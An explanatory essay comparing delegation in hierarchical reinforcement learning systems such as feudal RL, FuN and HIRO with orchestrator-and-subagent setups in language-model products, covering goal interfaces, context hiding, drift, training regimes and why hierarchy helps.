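# What hierarchical reinforcement learning results show about delegation among language-model agents

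## Managers and workers, orchestrators and subagents: how each kind of system delegates

In delegation between artificial agents, one agent sets a task and another carries it out. Two largely separate lines of work have produced systems like this. In hierarchical reinforcement learning (HRL), which goes back at least to the early 1990s, one program sets goals for another, and both usually learn by trial and error in a maze, a video game or a simulated robot. In language-model systems, a model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT writes instructions in ordinary language for other models, which do research or programming and report back. Often nobody has trained the models to work together.

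The manager and worker of hierarchical reinforcement learning (HRL) look much the same in a diagram as a language-model orchestrator and its subagent. HRL researchers have spent about thirty years finding out how delegation goes wrong. Whether a given finding applies unchanged to the newer systems depends mostly on details such as which of the two agents is learning and what score it learns from.

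### Policies, rewards and gradients

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines reinforcement learning as a framework for designing agents that learn from experience to maximise a reward. The reward is a single number. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and takes an action, then receives a reward and a new observation. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. Since a good action may lead to a reward only much later, the agent tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards, usually discounted so that a reward a hundred steps away counts for less than one now.

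In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable weights. Training means changing those weights so that the return goes up. The usual tool is the *gradient*, which gives, for each weight, how much the score would change if that weight moved slightly. A training algorithm estimates the gradient from recent experience, shifts every weight a little in the favourable direction, and repeats this a great many times. (When one network's output serves as another network's input, a gradient for the second can run back into the first and train that one too, unless the designers block it. This looks like a technicality, but it comes up again below.)

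HRL puts one policy, the *manager*, above another, the *worker*. In some systems, the manager picks from a set of skills called options, each a small policy with its own rule for when to stop. In others, the manager sets a goal, which the worker receives as an extra input alongside its observation. Goal-setting systems get most of the attention here because they more closely resemble a language model that hands out assignments. The *goal interface* is whatever carries the assignment from the upper level to the lower one.

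Such a system has two rewards. The *task reward* comes from the environment and measures success at the whole task, such as points in the game or arrival at the target. The worker receives the *intrinsic reward* for meeting the manager's goal, whether or not that helps with the task. Much of what follows depends on which rewards the manager and the worker each receive.

### The feudal maze

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) describes a maze-solving program modelled on a feudal fiefdom. Each manager has absolute power over its sub-managers, setting their tasks and deciding their rewards and punishments. Every manager except the top one must also satisfy a manager above it.

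Dayan and Hinton divide their grid maze into quarters, divide each quarter into quarters again, and so on, with a manager for every region at every level. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy has five commands. Four are compass directions that send the agent into the neighbouring region on that side, and the fifth tells it to search for the goal inside the current region. Only the search command makes sense at the top, where there is nowhere else to go, and only the compass commands make sense at the bottom. After a manager issues a command, control passes to the level below and returns only when the agent enters a different region at that manager's scale.

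Under *reward hiding*, one of two principles that govern what each level learns from, a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out its command "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers". A sub-manager therefore earns its reward even when the command was pointless, and earns nothing if it ignores the command but happens to do something useful. The advantage is that lower levels can learn while the upper levels still perform badly. For example, a sub-manager can become good at "go east" long before any manager has learned when going east is a good idea.

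*Information hiding* restricts what each level can see. Sub-managers do not know what task the super-manager gave their manager, and super-managers do not know how a manager carried out its task. Each manager sees the maze only at the level of detail of its own commands, and needs to know only whether the agent fulfilled a command and at what cost. Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that a sub-manager that knew the larger task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if every sub-manager knew everything, each would face a problem as large as the original one, and the hierarchy would serve no purpose.

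Under a less famous rule, a manager updates its estimate of how good a command is only if all the levels below did what they were told. Suppose a manager orders "north", but the agent goes east by mistake and reaches the goal. Without the rule, the manager would wrongly raise its estimate of "north".

On a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal program was slower at first than an ordinary learner with no hierarchy, because many low-level moves did not carry out the higher levels' commands. Later it learned much faster. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either program and advised care in reading the curves. The feudal program also learned skills the current goal did not require, such as efficient routes between regions it did not currently need to visit.

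### FuN: a direction in a learned space

In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to neural networks that play Atari games and move around 3D environments. Their system, FuN, has one manager and one worker.

At each time step, a perceptual network shared by both levels converts the screen image into a list of numbers. The manager turns that list into a summary of the situation, $s_t$, which is a point in a *latent* space, meaning one whose axes have no labels because training, not a human designer, determined what they represent. The manager then produces a goal $g_t$, an arrow of length one in the same space, which tells the worker to make the situation change in that direction. The worker adds up the arrows from the last several steps so that its instructions change smoothly, then combines the result with its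 own reading of the screen to get a probability for each button press. The design also omits the constant term that would have let the worker learn to substitute a fixed signal for the manager's input.

The worker's intrinsic reward is

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_{\cos}\left(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the manager's horizon, 10 steps in the experiments, and $i$ counts steps back from the present. The difference $s_t - s_{t-i}$ is the change in state over the last $i$ steps, and $g_{t-i}$ is the goal direction the manager set $i$ steps ago. The function $d_{\cos}$ is the cosine of the angle between the two: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The formula averages this cosine over the last ten goals, so the score depends on the direction of movement since each goal, not the distance.

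Dayan and Hinton would have stopped there and hidden the task reward from the worker. Vezhnevets and colleagues took what they call a softer approach and trained the worker to maximise a weighted sum,

$$R_t + \alpha R^I_t$$

where $R_t$ is the return from the task, $R^I_t$ is the return from the intrinsic reward, and $\alpha$ is a number that the designers choose. With $\alpha$ near zero the worker is more or less an ordinary game-playing agent with an arrow in its input. With a large $\alpha$ it mostly follows arrows.

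The manager learns from the task reward alone, by the rule

$$\nabla g_t = A^M_t\, \nabla_\theta\, d_{\cos}\left(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\right)$$

in which $\theta$ stands for the manager's weights and $A^M_t$, the *advantage*, is how much better the return turned out than the manager's own estimate of it. If things went better than expected, the update turns the arrow towards wherever the situation actually moved over the next $c$ steps. If they went worse, it turns the arrow away.

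This rule does not check whether the worker followed the manager's direction. Vezhnevets and colleagues justify it by assuming that a worker rewarded for following directions will eventually follow them, so that the direction the agent moved will roughly match the one the manager set. Dayan and Hinton discarded experience in which the lower levels had disobeyed, but FuN keeps it and relies on disobedience becoming rare.

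The designers blocked the gradient between the levels. If they had trained the whole system as a single network, letting the worker's gradients flow back into the manager, the manager's goal vectors would have been just more internal numbers, with nothing to make them represent directions for the worker to follow.

### HIRO: a change in the raw observation

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents HIRO, which does without the learned space. HIRO is tested mainly on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which has to reach a target and may have to push a block out of the way or into a gap to make a bridge. The observation includes the positions of the robot's body and joints, and the manager's goal is a desired change in those same numbers. A human could read from the goal how far the robot should move forward, how its torso should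 turn and where its front leg should go.

Every $c$ steps the manager looks at the state $s_t$ and issues a new goal $g_t$, which means "bring the observation close to $s_t + g_t$". On the steps in between, a fixed formula subtracts whatever ground the robot has covered, so that the target stays put while the robot moves:

$$g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$$

The worker's reward at each step is minus the distance that remains:

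$$r_t = -\left\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \right\rVert_2$$

The symbol $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the worker's action, and the double bars with the small 2 mean the straight-line distance, calculated from all the positional numbers together.

In an example with one coordinate, the robot stands at 2 and the goal is +3, so the target is 5. One step later the robot is at 2.5, so the worker's reward is −2.5 and the goal for the next step is +2.5. If the robot then reaches 3.5, the reward is −1.5. The highest possible reward is zero, which the worker gets when the robot is exactly at the target. When the goal includes all the coordinates, a robot whose body is in the right place still loses reward if its legs are at the wrong angles, because Nachum and colleagues did not distinguish between body position and leg angles.

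HIRO's worker learns only from this distance, and the manager receives the task reward summed over the $c$ steps. HIRO therefore keeps Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding, which FuN relaxed. This might help an ant robot with a block in its way, because getting past the block may take the robot further from its target for a while, and the worker's reward has no term that penalizes the detour.

FuN and HIRO both use *joint training*, meaning that the two levels learn over the same period, whether or not gradients pass between them. The worker's response to a given goal therefore changes during training, so HIRO corrects for this when it reuses old experience.

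### One assignment through a language-model system

A language model works from what it learned in training and the text currently in its *context window*, the stretch of text it can take in at one time. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an Anthropic engineering post from June 2025, defines an agent as a language model using tools in a loop. The model writes a request to open a file or search the web, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next request. The agent that divides up the work is the *orchestrator* (developers also call it the lead, root, main or parent agent), and the agents it assigns work to are *subagents*.

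Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, give a compact notation for an assignment:

$$\Phi = (I, C, T, M)$$

$I$ is the instruction, $C$ the context that goes with it, $T$ the set of tools and $M$ the model that will do the work. In the paper's own system, the orchestrator chooses all four afresh for each subtask. In commercial products, a developer has often set some of them beforehand.

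Take an example from Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation of a kit for building agents on Claude. A user asks for a security review of a program's authentication module, the code that checks who is logging in. The developer has already defined a subagent for reviewing code. The definition includes a one-line description of when to use it, and a *system prompt*, a standing text that casts the subagent as a code review specialist and lists what to look for. The orchestrator has the description in its context, finds that the request matches, and calls a tool that starts the subagent. (How readily this happens depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the coding agent Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks for them.)

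The orchestrator writes an instruction for the subagent when it makes the call. Anthropic recommends that the instruction contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. OpenAI's guide for the newer GPT-6 Astra gives an example in which the user supplies two sets of release notes. The developer directs the main agent to give each set to a separate subagent, which must extract the changes customers will see and the steps they must take, "using only its release notes". This direction includes both an objective and a boundary, but the main agent still chooses the exact wording each subagent receives.

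In Anthropic's kit, a subagent gets its own system prompt, the orchestrator's instruction, the definitions of its tools and, by default, a file of standing notes about the project. It does not get the orchestrator's system prompt, the conversation with the user, or the results of the orchestrator's earlier lookups. If the user said twenty messages ago that the login code must keep working with an old database, the reviewer will not have that information unless the orchestrator includes it in the instruction. Anthropic therefore tells developers to include file paths, error messages and decisions in the instruction. The exception is a *fork*, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide to the GPT-5.6 models, describes an orchestrator that sets how much of its context to pass on each time it creates a subagent.

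This is close to Dayan and Hinton's information hiding, though the reasons for it are different. The fixed texts that OpenAI's software adds for every agent also resemble it slightly. The root agent's text describes a team working "to fulfill the user's goals", while the subagents' text describes a team working "to complete a task".

The code reviewer in Anthropic's example can read files, search their contents and look them up by name, but it cannot edit anything. It runs on Claude Sonnet, whatever model the orchestrator is using. Anthropic points out elsewhere that a subagent without editing tools can still change files if it has access to a command line. In the GPT-5.6 version of OpenAI's system, by contrast, all the agents share one model and one set of tools.

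The subagent then works in its own loop, with the model deciding what to do next after each result. The reviewer might list the files in the module, search them for the place where the program compares passwords, read that file, and then read another file it relies on. The subagents in Anthropic's 2025 research system searched the web the same way, judging each set of results, looking for gaps and rewording the next query. The prompts suggested 10 to 15 tool calls per subagent for a straightforward comparison. The lead agent could not steer the subagents while they worked, and it waited for the whole batch to finish. Newer systems are more flexible. In OpenAI's, an orchestrator can message or interrupt a running subagent or give it more work afterwards, and subagents can create their own subagents.

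When the subagent stops, its final message goes back to the orchestrator. In Anthropic's kit, the orchestrator receives only that message, without the subagent's searches, files or dead ends. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives an example in which a subagent reads a customer's full order history and the main agent receives only 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of it. In the system of Ruan and colleagues, the report typically contains a short summary, any relevant files or references, and error messages if something failed. The orchestrator reads the report and either delegates again or writes its answer to the user, which may well shorten the report further.

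A person cannot always check an assignment against the original request. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system, for example, the messages between agents reach the developer's application encrypted.

Unlike the worker in an HRL system, the subagent receives no reward during this sequence. The orchestrator may find the report poor and order more work, but it does so by writing more text, and neither model's weights change during the job. The subagent follows the instruction, to the extent that it does, because of earlier training. Developers can train an orchestrator for its role, as Ruan and colleagues did in one experiment by having it imitate expert examples, but delegation works without that step. In FuN or HIRO, by contrast, an untrained worker would do nothing sensible with a goal.

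### What counts as drift

*Drift* is any growing gap between the task given to the top level and what the lower levels work towards. A slip that the next step corrects, such as opening the wrong file, is not drift. The gap can grow during training, as rewards make a worker better at the wrong thing, or within a single job, as each step builds on the one before.

A worker that does exactly what it was told has still drifted if the order no longer matches the task. OpenAI uses "drift" for a subagent that wanders off into "adjacent work", which is one case of it.

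In the feudal maze, training can make the system steadily more efficient at travelling to the wrong place. Suppose the goal lies to the west, but a manager that is still learning keeps ordering "south". Each time the sub-manager takes the agent south, it earns its reward and becomes slightly better at going south. This continues until the manager's own failures teach it to give a different order. Dayan and Hinton accepted this deliberately, because skill at going south will be useful if the goal ever moves there.

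In the early days of Anthropic's research system, the lead language-model agent gave its subagents short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic describes this as subagents misinterpreting the task, but the 2021 crisis was also a semiconductor shortage. The instruction gave the subagent little indication of which shortage was meant, and any search it based on earlier results was likely to turn up more about 2021.

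## When a result about one kind of delegation applies to the other

The sub-manager became good at going south when the goal lay to the west, and the subagent researched the wrong semiconductor shortage. Both did competent work on the wrong thing, but the failures differ because only the sub-manager was learning. A new subagent with a clearer instruction would have started without the error.

An argument that carries a finding from HRL over to language models therefore needs more than a resemblance. Spelled out, it runs like this:

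1. A certain mechanism causes drift in an HRL system.
2. That mechanism depends on certain conditions.
3. A particular language-model system meets those conditions.
4. So the same mechanism probably operates there too.

The argument from the maze example assumes that the lower level is still learning and that its reward depends on the order, regardless of whether the order helps with the task. Anthropic's subagents don't learn during a job, so the argument doesn't apply to them, and the explanation must be something else, in this case a vague instruction.

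### Where the argument can break down

An HRL finding may be narrower than it sounds. For example, results differ on whether a manager should set goals in a space that it learns for itself. FuN does this, and it beat an ordinary network without a hierarchy on several Atari games. Nachum and colleagues then tried a FuN-style learned goal space in their own system, HIRO, on a simulated ant. With goals in the robot's own coordinates, HIRO succeeded in 99% of attempts at a maze, 92% at a task with a block in the way, and 66% at a task that needs a bridge. With the learned goal space, the success rate was zero on all three. The difference between the two papers may come from their setups. FuN's code was not public, so Nachum and colleagues had to rebuild its main features themselves, and the ant's observations are a short list of positions, while an Atari game's are screens of pixels. Citing only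 one of the papers could therefore make it seem that learned goals work in general, or that they fail in general.

It can also be unclear which conditions a result depends on. Nachum and colleagues attribute the zeros to timing. A worker whose goals are raw coordinates gets a useful reward from the first steps of training, whereas goals in a learned space mean little until the system has trained that space. If that is right, the failure requires goals that start out meaningless, and an orchestrator that writes English doesn't have this problem. But the experiment compared two goal spaces without isolating the reason for the difference. The learned space might also have lost information the worker needed, such as the angle of a leg. The failure would then depend on goals leaving out information, as written instructions often do, and the result would be a warning about language-model systems.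 Nobody has tested which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether the result applies to those systems.

*MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, treats Claude Code, Codex and the coding tool Cursor as examples of one pattern of delegation. That grouping is fair as a description of their structure, but the conditions behind HRL findings mostly concern training, and there is little public information about how these systems were trained. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed what companies had published up to May 2026. Moonshot had disclosed that it trained the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning. The material on Codex and Claude Code described how the products delegate, but not whether they were trained to coordinate agents.

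There have been hints since. OpenAI describes the ultra setting in ChatGPT as a primary agent with subagents working in parallel. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, quotes a description of those subagents as "trained to cooperate". Readers can't tell from this second-hand phrase which agent's weights were changed, or for what reward. For some of the most widely used products, then, outsiders often don't know whether the conditions are met.

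Even if all the conditions hold, the conclusion is only an expectation, because the language-model system may have something the HRL system lacked, such as an automatic check on finished work, that cancels the effect. It is probably easier to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a system won't drift because it lacks the conditions for one HRL mechanism. The other reasons to expect drift still apply. For example, the subagent with the semiconductor assignment drifted without any learning.

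### What differs between the systems

Zhang treats HRL as only an analogy for orchestration, on the grounds that HRL controllers usually choose among predefined skills, while subagents communicate in ordinary language, call tools and return summaries. This description fits systems with hand-designed skills, but it fits FuN and HIRO less well because their managers learn what goals to set. FuN and HIRO also differ from each other in ways that matter for the comparison.

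| | FuN | HIRO | Language-model systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the goal consists of | A direction in a learned space | A change in the robot's positions and joint readings | A written instruction, sometimes with files or other context |
| Where its meaning comes from | The training of the manager, and the worker's reward for moving that way | The coordinates themselves | The models' earlier training on language, plus whatever the prompts define |
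| What the lower level trained for | Following directions and earning task reward | Reaching the manager's targets | Following instructions and using tools in general; in some systems, also this role |
| Which level changes, and when | Both, over the same period | Both, over the same period | Usually neither during a job; before that, either, both or neither |
| What the upper level observes | The same screen as the worker | The robot's state, every $c$ steps | Often only the subagent's final report |

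Neither FuN nor HIRO fits the description of two HRL networks learning a private code through joint gradient training. In FuN, no gradients pass between the levels. Vezhnevets and colleagues tried joint gradient training in another version, which used the worker's gradients to train the manager's goals and had no intrinsic reward, but it performed significantly worse than FuN. HIRO has no private code because its goals are plain coordinates, so a result about invented codes has to come from FuN or a similar system.

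In language-model systems, the orchestrator and subagent are often the same model rather than two models trained separately. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines a subagent as "an isolated Claude instance". *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. All of them ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and only the prompt distinguished the lead from the 999 helpers. It instructed the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear.

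*COLLATOR* (2026) is one intermediate case. Its orchestrator starts as a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and assigns work to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 or 32 billion, so the smallest worker is the same model as the orchestrator before training.

We can learn little from HRL about delegation between copies of a model. A HIRO worker moves joints towards a target and could not do the manager's job, whereas any of the 999 helpers could have been the lead. Copies also start with the same understanding of the words in an instruction, which removes one source of misunderstanding, although they still don't share a context.

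FuN's manager sees the game and HIRO's manager sees the robot (last row of the table), so if the worker goes the wrong way, the manager can observe where it ended up. Dayan and Hinton's rule that a manager should learn from a command only if the levels below carried it out requires somebody to know whether they did. An orchestrator that receives only a report has to rely on the subagent's account of what it did. Developers can improve on this by giving the orchestrator another way to check. In the Fermat project, the agents logged finished work in a shared database, and a grader checked each proof they submitted to the common repository, so nobody had to rely on a summary to know the state of the work.

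### Four ways to train a language-model system

Zhang sorts training methods largely by how they divide credit among the agents. Whose weights change matters more for judging whether HRL results apply to language-model agents, because so many HRL mechanisms work through learning. Sorting the methods by whose weights change gives four regimes.

The simplest approach is *no training for delegation*. Developers use prompts and ordinary software to arrange delegation among existing models. *SemaClaw* (2026), a system for building personal assistants, appears to take this approach: "The interface between orchestrator and subagent is fundamentally a prompt". The orchestrator needs to know which subagent it is addressing and what kinds of task that subagent handles well, but not how the subagent works inside. The drawback is that the result depends on how well the orchestrator words the task, since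 no fixed format requires it to supply missing details.

An untrained HRL worker can do nothing with a goal, yet delegation to a language-model subagent works. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests a reason. Agents have been good at using tools for some time, and they work together efficiently when they can treat another agent as a tool, sending it a prompt and getting back a response or a file. They do worse when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers. Delegation to a subagent is the easy case because it uses a skill that the models learned for something else.

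HRL mechanisms that need a level to learn during the arrangement cannot operate in this regime. But "no training for delegation" describes only what the builders of the system did, and the company that made the model may have trained it to delegate. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for developers who find that agents start more subagents than the task needs. A model with a tendency like that had it before the builders used the model, whether it came from training in delegation or from something more general.

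In the second regime, *a trained orchestrator with frozen subagents*, only the orchestrator learns. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) updates the orchestrator's weights and treats the agents that carry out its plans as part of the environment. Its training rewards task success, low cost, and well-formed, executable plans. Zhang calls this regime the cheapest and the most common in practice, and places the first stage of Kimi K2.5's training in it. Nachum and colleagues tried the direct counterpart in HRL, training the worker first, freezing it, and then training the manager alone.

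Frozen subagents cannot get better at following a pointless order, so that part of the feudal maze result does not apply to them. The orchestrator can still learn to make useless plans. If a kind of plan scores well on form and cost, training will favour it. Of the three rewards, only the task reward discourages a plan that does not help with the task.

A third possibility is to train one set of weights in both roles. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (2025) presents MATPO, in which a single model serves as planner and worker, with a different system prompt for each role. This avoids running a separate engine for each model to generate training examples, and the model might benefit from experience of more than one role. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses the same design and optimises the whole process, from the planner's reasoning to the workers' tool calls, as a single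 sequence.

MATPO uses the same parameters for the planner and the worker, so an update from its experience as a worker also changes the planner, even if no gradient passes back through the instruction. FuN and HIRO have nothing quite like this. Only the prompt separates MATPO's two levels, without anything like FuN's blocked gradient to keep them apart. A finding about how one network adapts to another may therefore not apply to MATPO, and a different problem could arise, in which learning one role damages the other.

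*Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) compares three ways of training a planner and an actor: the planner alone, the actor alone, and both together with shared weights. Training the planner alone gave the best overall performance and the steadiest improvement. The paper attributes the shared model's weaker results to "role confusion", since that model had to learn long-range planning and precise low-level actions at once. This explanation is plausible, but the paper did not test a planner and an actor that learn together with separate weights, so its results can't separate the effect of sharing weights from the effect of training both levels.

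That missing arrangement, *separate models trained together*, is the fourth regime and the closest to FuN and HIRO. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) describes M-GRPO, a method that trains a main agent on one server and a subagent on another. The system makes eight attempts at each query. The first server updates the main agent and writes its rewards to a shared database. The second server reads the rewards it needs, computes the subagent's own, and updates the subagent. The two models are trained jointly, but the servers exchange only numbers, and no gradients pass between the levels, as in FuN. The subagent's reward also depends partly on how the main agent did, as the worker's does in FuN but not in HIRO.

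*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) directly compares shared and separate weights. It trains teams with an orchestrator, three workers and a synthesizer that combines their results. In one version, all the roles share a single adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a model. In another, the roles learn separately. The transfer argument requires comparisons like this because they change one condition and keep the division of labour the same.

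### Feudal networks as a template

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes the boldest claim that HRL carries over. It proposes a framework for large future markets in which agents hire one another, and singles out feudal HRL as a "potential template" for learned delegation. (Osindero also co-created FuN.) The paper argues that because a feudal manager learns which subgoals lead to long-term reward without having to master the worker's actions, its delegation policy can be "robust to the specific implementation details of the Worker" and adapt where hand-written rules would not.

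Vezhnevets and colleagues tested whether what FuN learned at one timescale carried over to another. They first trained it to choose a button and hold it for four frames, as Atari agents usually do. They then copied its weights into a version that chose a button on every frame, and stretched the manager's timing by a factor of four to match. After further training, the transferred version did significantly better than FuN trained from scratch, and better than an ordinary network, whether transferred or trained from scratch. Transfer helped FuN on every game they tried, but it helped the ordinary network only on *Ms. Pacman*.

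This is a real result, but the worker was transferred along with the manager, and both kept their old weights and went on learning. A proper test of the claim would keep the manager and attach a worker that had never received that manager's goals. Vezhnevets and colleagues were more careful, and offered the experiment as evidence towards the possibility of moving a manager between, say, robots with different bodies.

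HIRO has to correct for a changing worker, which is a reason to doubt the strong version of the claim that the manager is "robust to implementation details." The manager's policy doesn't have to specify which joints to move, but it does have to account for what will happen when it sets a goal, and that depends on the worker.

The conditions also fit a market poorly. FuN's worker learned to interpret one particular manager's goal directions while being rewarded for following them. A hired agent will usually have been trained by another company, and Tomašev and colleagues expect some agents to act for other people, with objectives the delegator doesn't know. M-GRPO is much closer to the feudal arrangement, but a single developer trains both of its models.

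Language-model systems are robust in a way that FuN is not, because an orchestrator can send the same English instruction to a model it has never worked with, and a competent model will make some sense of it. This robustness comes from language, not from feudal training, and training the orchestrator might even reduce it. The orchestrator in *COLLATOR* learns when a small worker will do and when a task needs a large one. That lesson is specific to the models behind the worker labels, so it may no longer be true if a developer swaps them for others.

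Tomašev and colleagues concede that HRL has no explicit way to handle a lower level that fails or to coordinate on the fly, and they borrow contracts, monitoring and reputation from human organisations and markets. This leaves one part of the HRL template, the advice to learn how to divide up work instead of writing the rules by hand. That advice seems sound, and *E$^3$-Orch* already follows it. It uses plans in place of latent goals, and its frozen executors were never trained by reward to obey this orchestrator.

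## Why dividing work between two levels helps in each case

Learning how to divide work is worthwhile only if dividing it helps, and a hierarchy can help for different reasons. The reason matters when choosing a remedy for drift. For example, an orchestrator could prevent many misunderstandings by passing its whole conversation to every subagent, but this would defeat the purpose of a subagent that was meant to work in a short, clean context.

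### Four explanations for the success of HRL

Hierarchical agents such as HIRO succeed on hard simulated-robot tasks where single-level agents make almost no progress. The reason isn't obvious, because if an agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, a single policy that picks an action at every step can in principle do as well as any hierarchy.

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the reason with four tasks for the simulated ant. In AntMaze the robot walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor, and in AntPush it must shove a block aside to reach its target. In AntBlock and AntBlockMaze it pushes a small block to a target location. They tested four explanations:

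- The manager decides only once every $c$ steps, so its episodes are effectively shorter, and the effect of a reward reaches its early decisions sooner.
- The manager keeps each goal for several steps, so the robot explores in sustained movements. A robot that picks a random direction and keeps to it for ten steps usually gets further than one that picks again at every step.
- It is easier to learn the value of a goal such as "two metres east" than the value of a force on one joint.
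- Trying out random goals teaches the robot more than trying out random forces on its joints.

So the hierarchy might help the agent learn from its experience, or it might help the agent collect better experience in the first place.

HIRO normally uses the same $c$ for how many steps the manager keeps a goal and how many steps of reward go into each of the manager's training examples. Nachum and colleagues varied the two independently. Training on more than one step of reward was crucial in AntMaze and AntPush, but adding further steps brought no clear gain. Keeping goals for longer during exploration tended to help on every task except AntMaze. However, even a manager that changed its goal at every step often made some progress, unlike the single-level agents, so the time scale alone couldn't explain the advantage of using two levels.

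Next they trained a *shadow agent*, an ordinary single-level learner, alongside HIRO. About 70% of its training data came from its own attempts and 30% from HIRO's. If the manager's goals made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have fallen behind even when learning from HIRO's experience, because it still had to learn about forces on joints.

How well it did depended on *multi-step rewards*. A standard learner of this type keeps an estimate $Q(s_t, a_t)$ of how good action $a_t$ is in state $s_t$, and moves that estimate towards

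$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

which is the reward for one step plus the estimate for the next step, discounted by $\gamma$. If the only reward lies at the end of a corridor, good estimates spread back from there one step at a time. With multi-step rewards, the learner uses

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+n-1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+n}, a_{t+n})$$

and they spread back $n$ steps at a time. With $n = 3$, the shadow agent matched HIRO on every task but AntMaze, where it did slightly worse. Multi-step rewards weren't enough without HIRO's experience: a single-level agent that had them but collected all its own data made almost no progress.

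The last test removed the manager. In Explore & Exploit, one policy learns to earn the task reward and another learns to reach randomly chosen goals. The system periodically picks one of them at random to control the robot, with a 20% chance of picking the goal-reaching policy. In a second method, Switching Ensemble, five policies all learn from the task reward and take control at random. Each method roughly matched HRL on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse than HRL on AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble did worse on AntPush.

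Nachum and colleagues conclude that hierarchy helped on these tasks mostly by improving exploration. They limit the claim to the designs and tasks they tried and didn't test whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer its skills to new tasks.

The goals in Explore & Exploit were random and unrelated to the task. They were useful because pursuing them produced experience from which the other policy could learn. But if no model is learning from the job, as with the semiconductor research, a competent report on the wrong subject is mostly wasted work.

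### Hierarchy without exploration

*Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) points out that exploration can't be the whole explanation, because hierarchical methods still do better in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts and does no exploring. On one large maze for the ant, the hierarchical method HIQL succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 16% for a single-level policy based on the same kind of value estimates.

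Dividing work between two levels helps partly because distant goals make it hard to tell good actions from bad ones. Suppose that reaching a goal earns a reward of 1 and that each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.99. For a goal 500 steps away, one wasted step lowers the return from about 0.00657 to 0.00650, and even a small error in the agent's estimates can hide that difference. For a subgoal 25 steps away, one wasted step lowers the return from about 0.778 to 0.770, a drop more than a hundred times as large.

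Zhou and Kao tested this by training a single-level policy, using progress towards a subgoal to evaluate each action. It reached 55%, so clearer comparisons accounted for only part of the gap. They attribute the rest to the training data. In a recorded walk, most steps are good for reaching the walker's position a moment later, but few are good for reaching a distant goal. HIQL's lower level trains with the nearby positions as its goals.

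They then built a method, SAW, that keeps these advantages without the hierarchy. SAW first trains a policy on nearby goals. It then trains a second policy for distant goals by having it imitate what the first would do on the way to a subgoal, with more weight on subgoals that bring the agent closer to its destination. Only the second policy acts after training. Across 20 datasets, SAW matched or beat the earlier methods, and it was the only one with more than trivial success in the largest maze for a simulated humanoid.

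These results suggest that a hierarchy in HRL is largely a training aid, which designers can sometimes remove after training. Without it, no goals pass between levels, so there can be no mismatch between them. The equivalent for a language-model system is to do the whole job in one context. Whether that is a good idea depends on why the work was divided among several agents.

### What an orchestrator is for

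Anthropic gives three reasons for using several agents, all of which concern performing the current task rather than learning. The first is to keep irrelevant text out of an agent's context window, because a model's answers can get worse as such text accumulates. In Anthropic's customer-support example, a single order lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens. The software developer Simon Willison considers saving context the key benefit. The second reason is that agents can work in parallel. The third is specialisation, since an agent with more than about 20 tools often has trouble choosing the right one. Anthropic describes a system with over 40 tools for customer records, marketing and messaging, and recommends a separate agent for each area.

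Anthropic sees thoroughness as the main benefit of parallel subagents. According to its guide to multi-agent systems, running subtasks in parallel is faster than running them one after another, but the whole system often takes longer than a single agent would because it does much more computation. In the documentation for its agent kit, however, Anthropic says that parallel subagents speed up complex work, and Kimi K2.5's parallel subagents do finish sooner than a single agent.

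Multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent does for an equivalent task. The often-quoted figure of 15 times compares them with ordinary chats. Anthropic has also seen teams spend months building an elaborate multi-agent system and then find that a better prompt for a single agent worked just as well.

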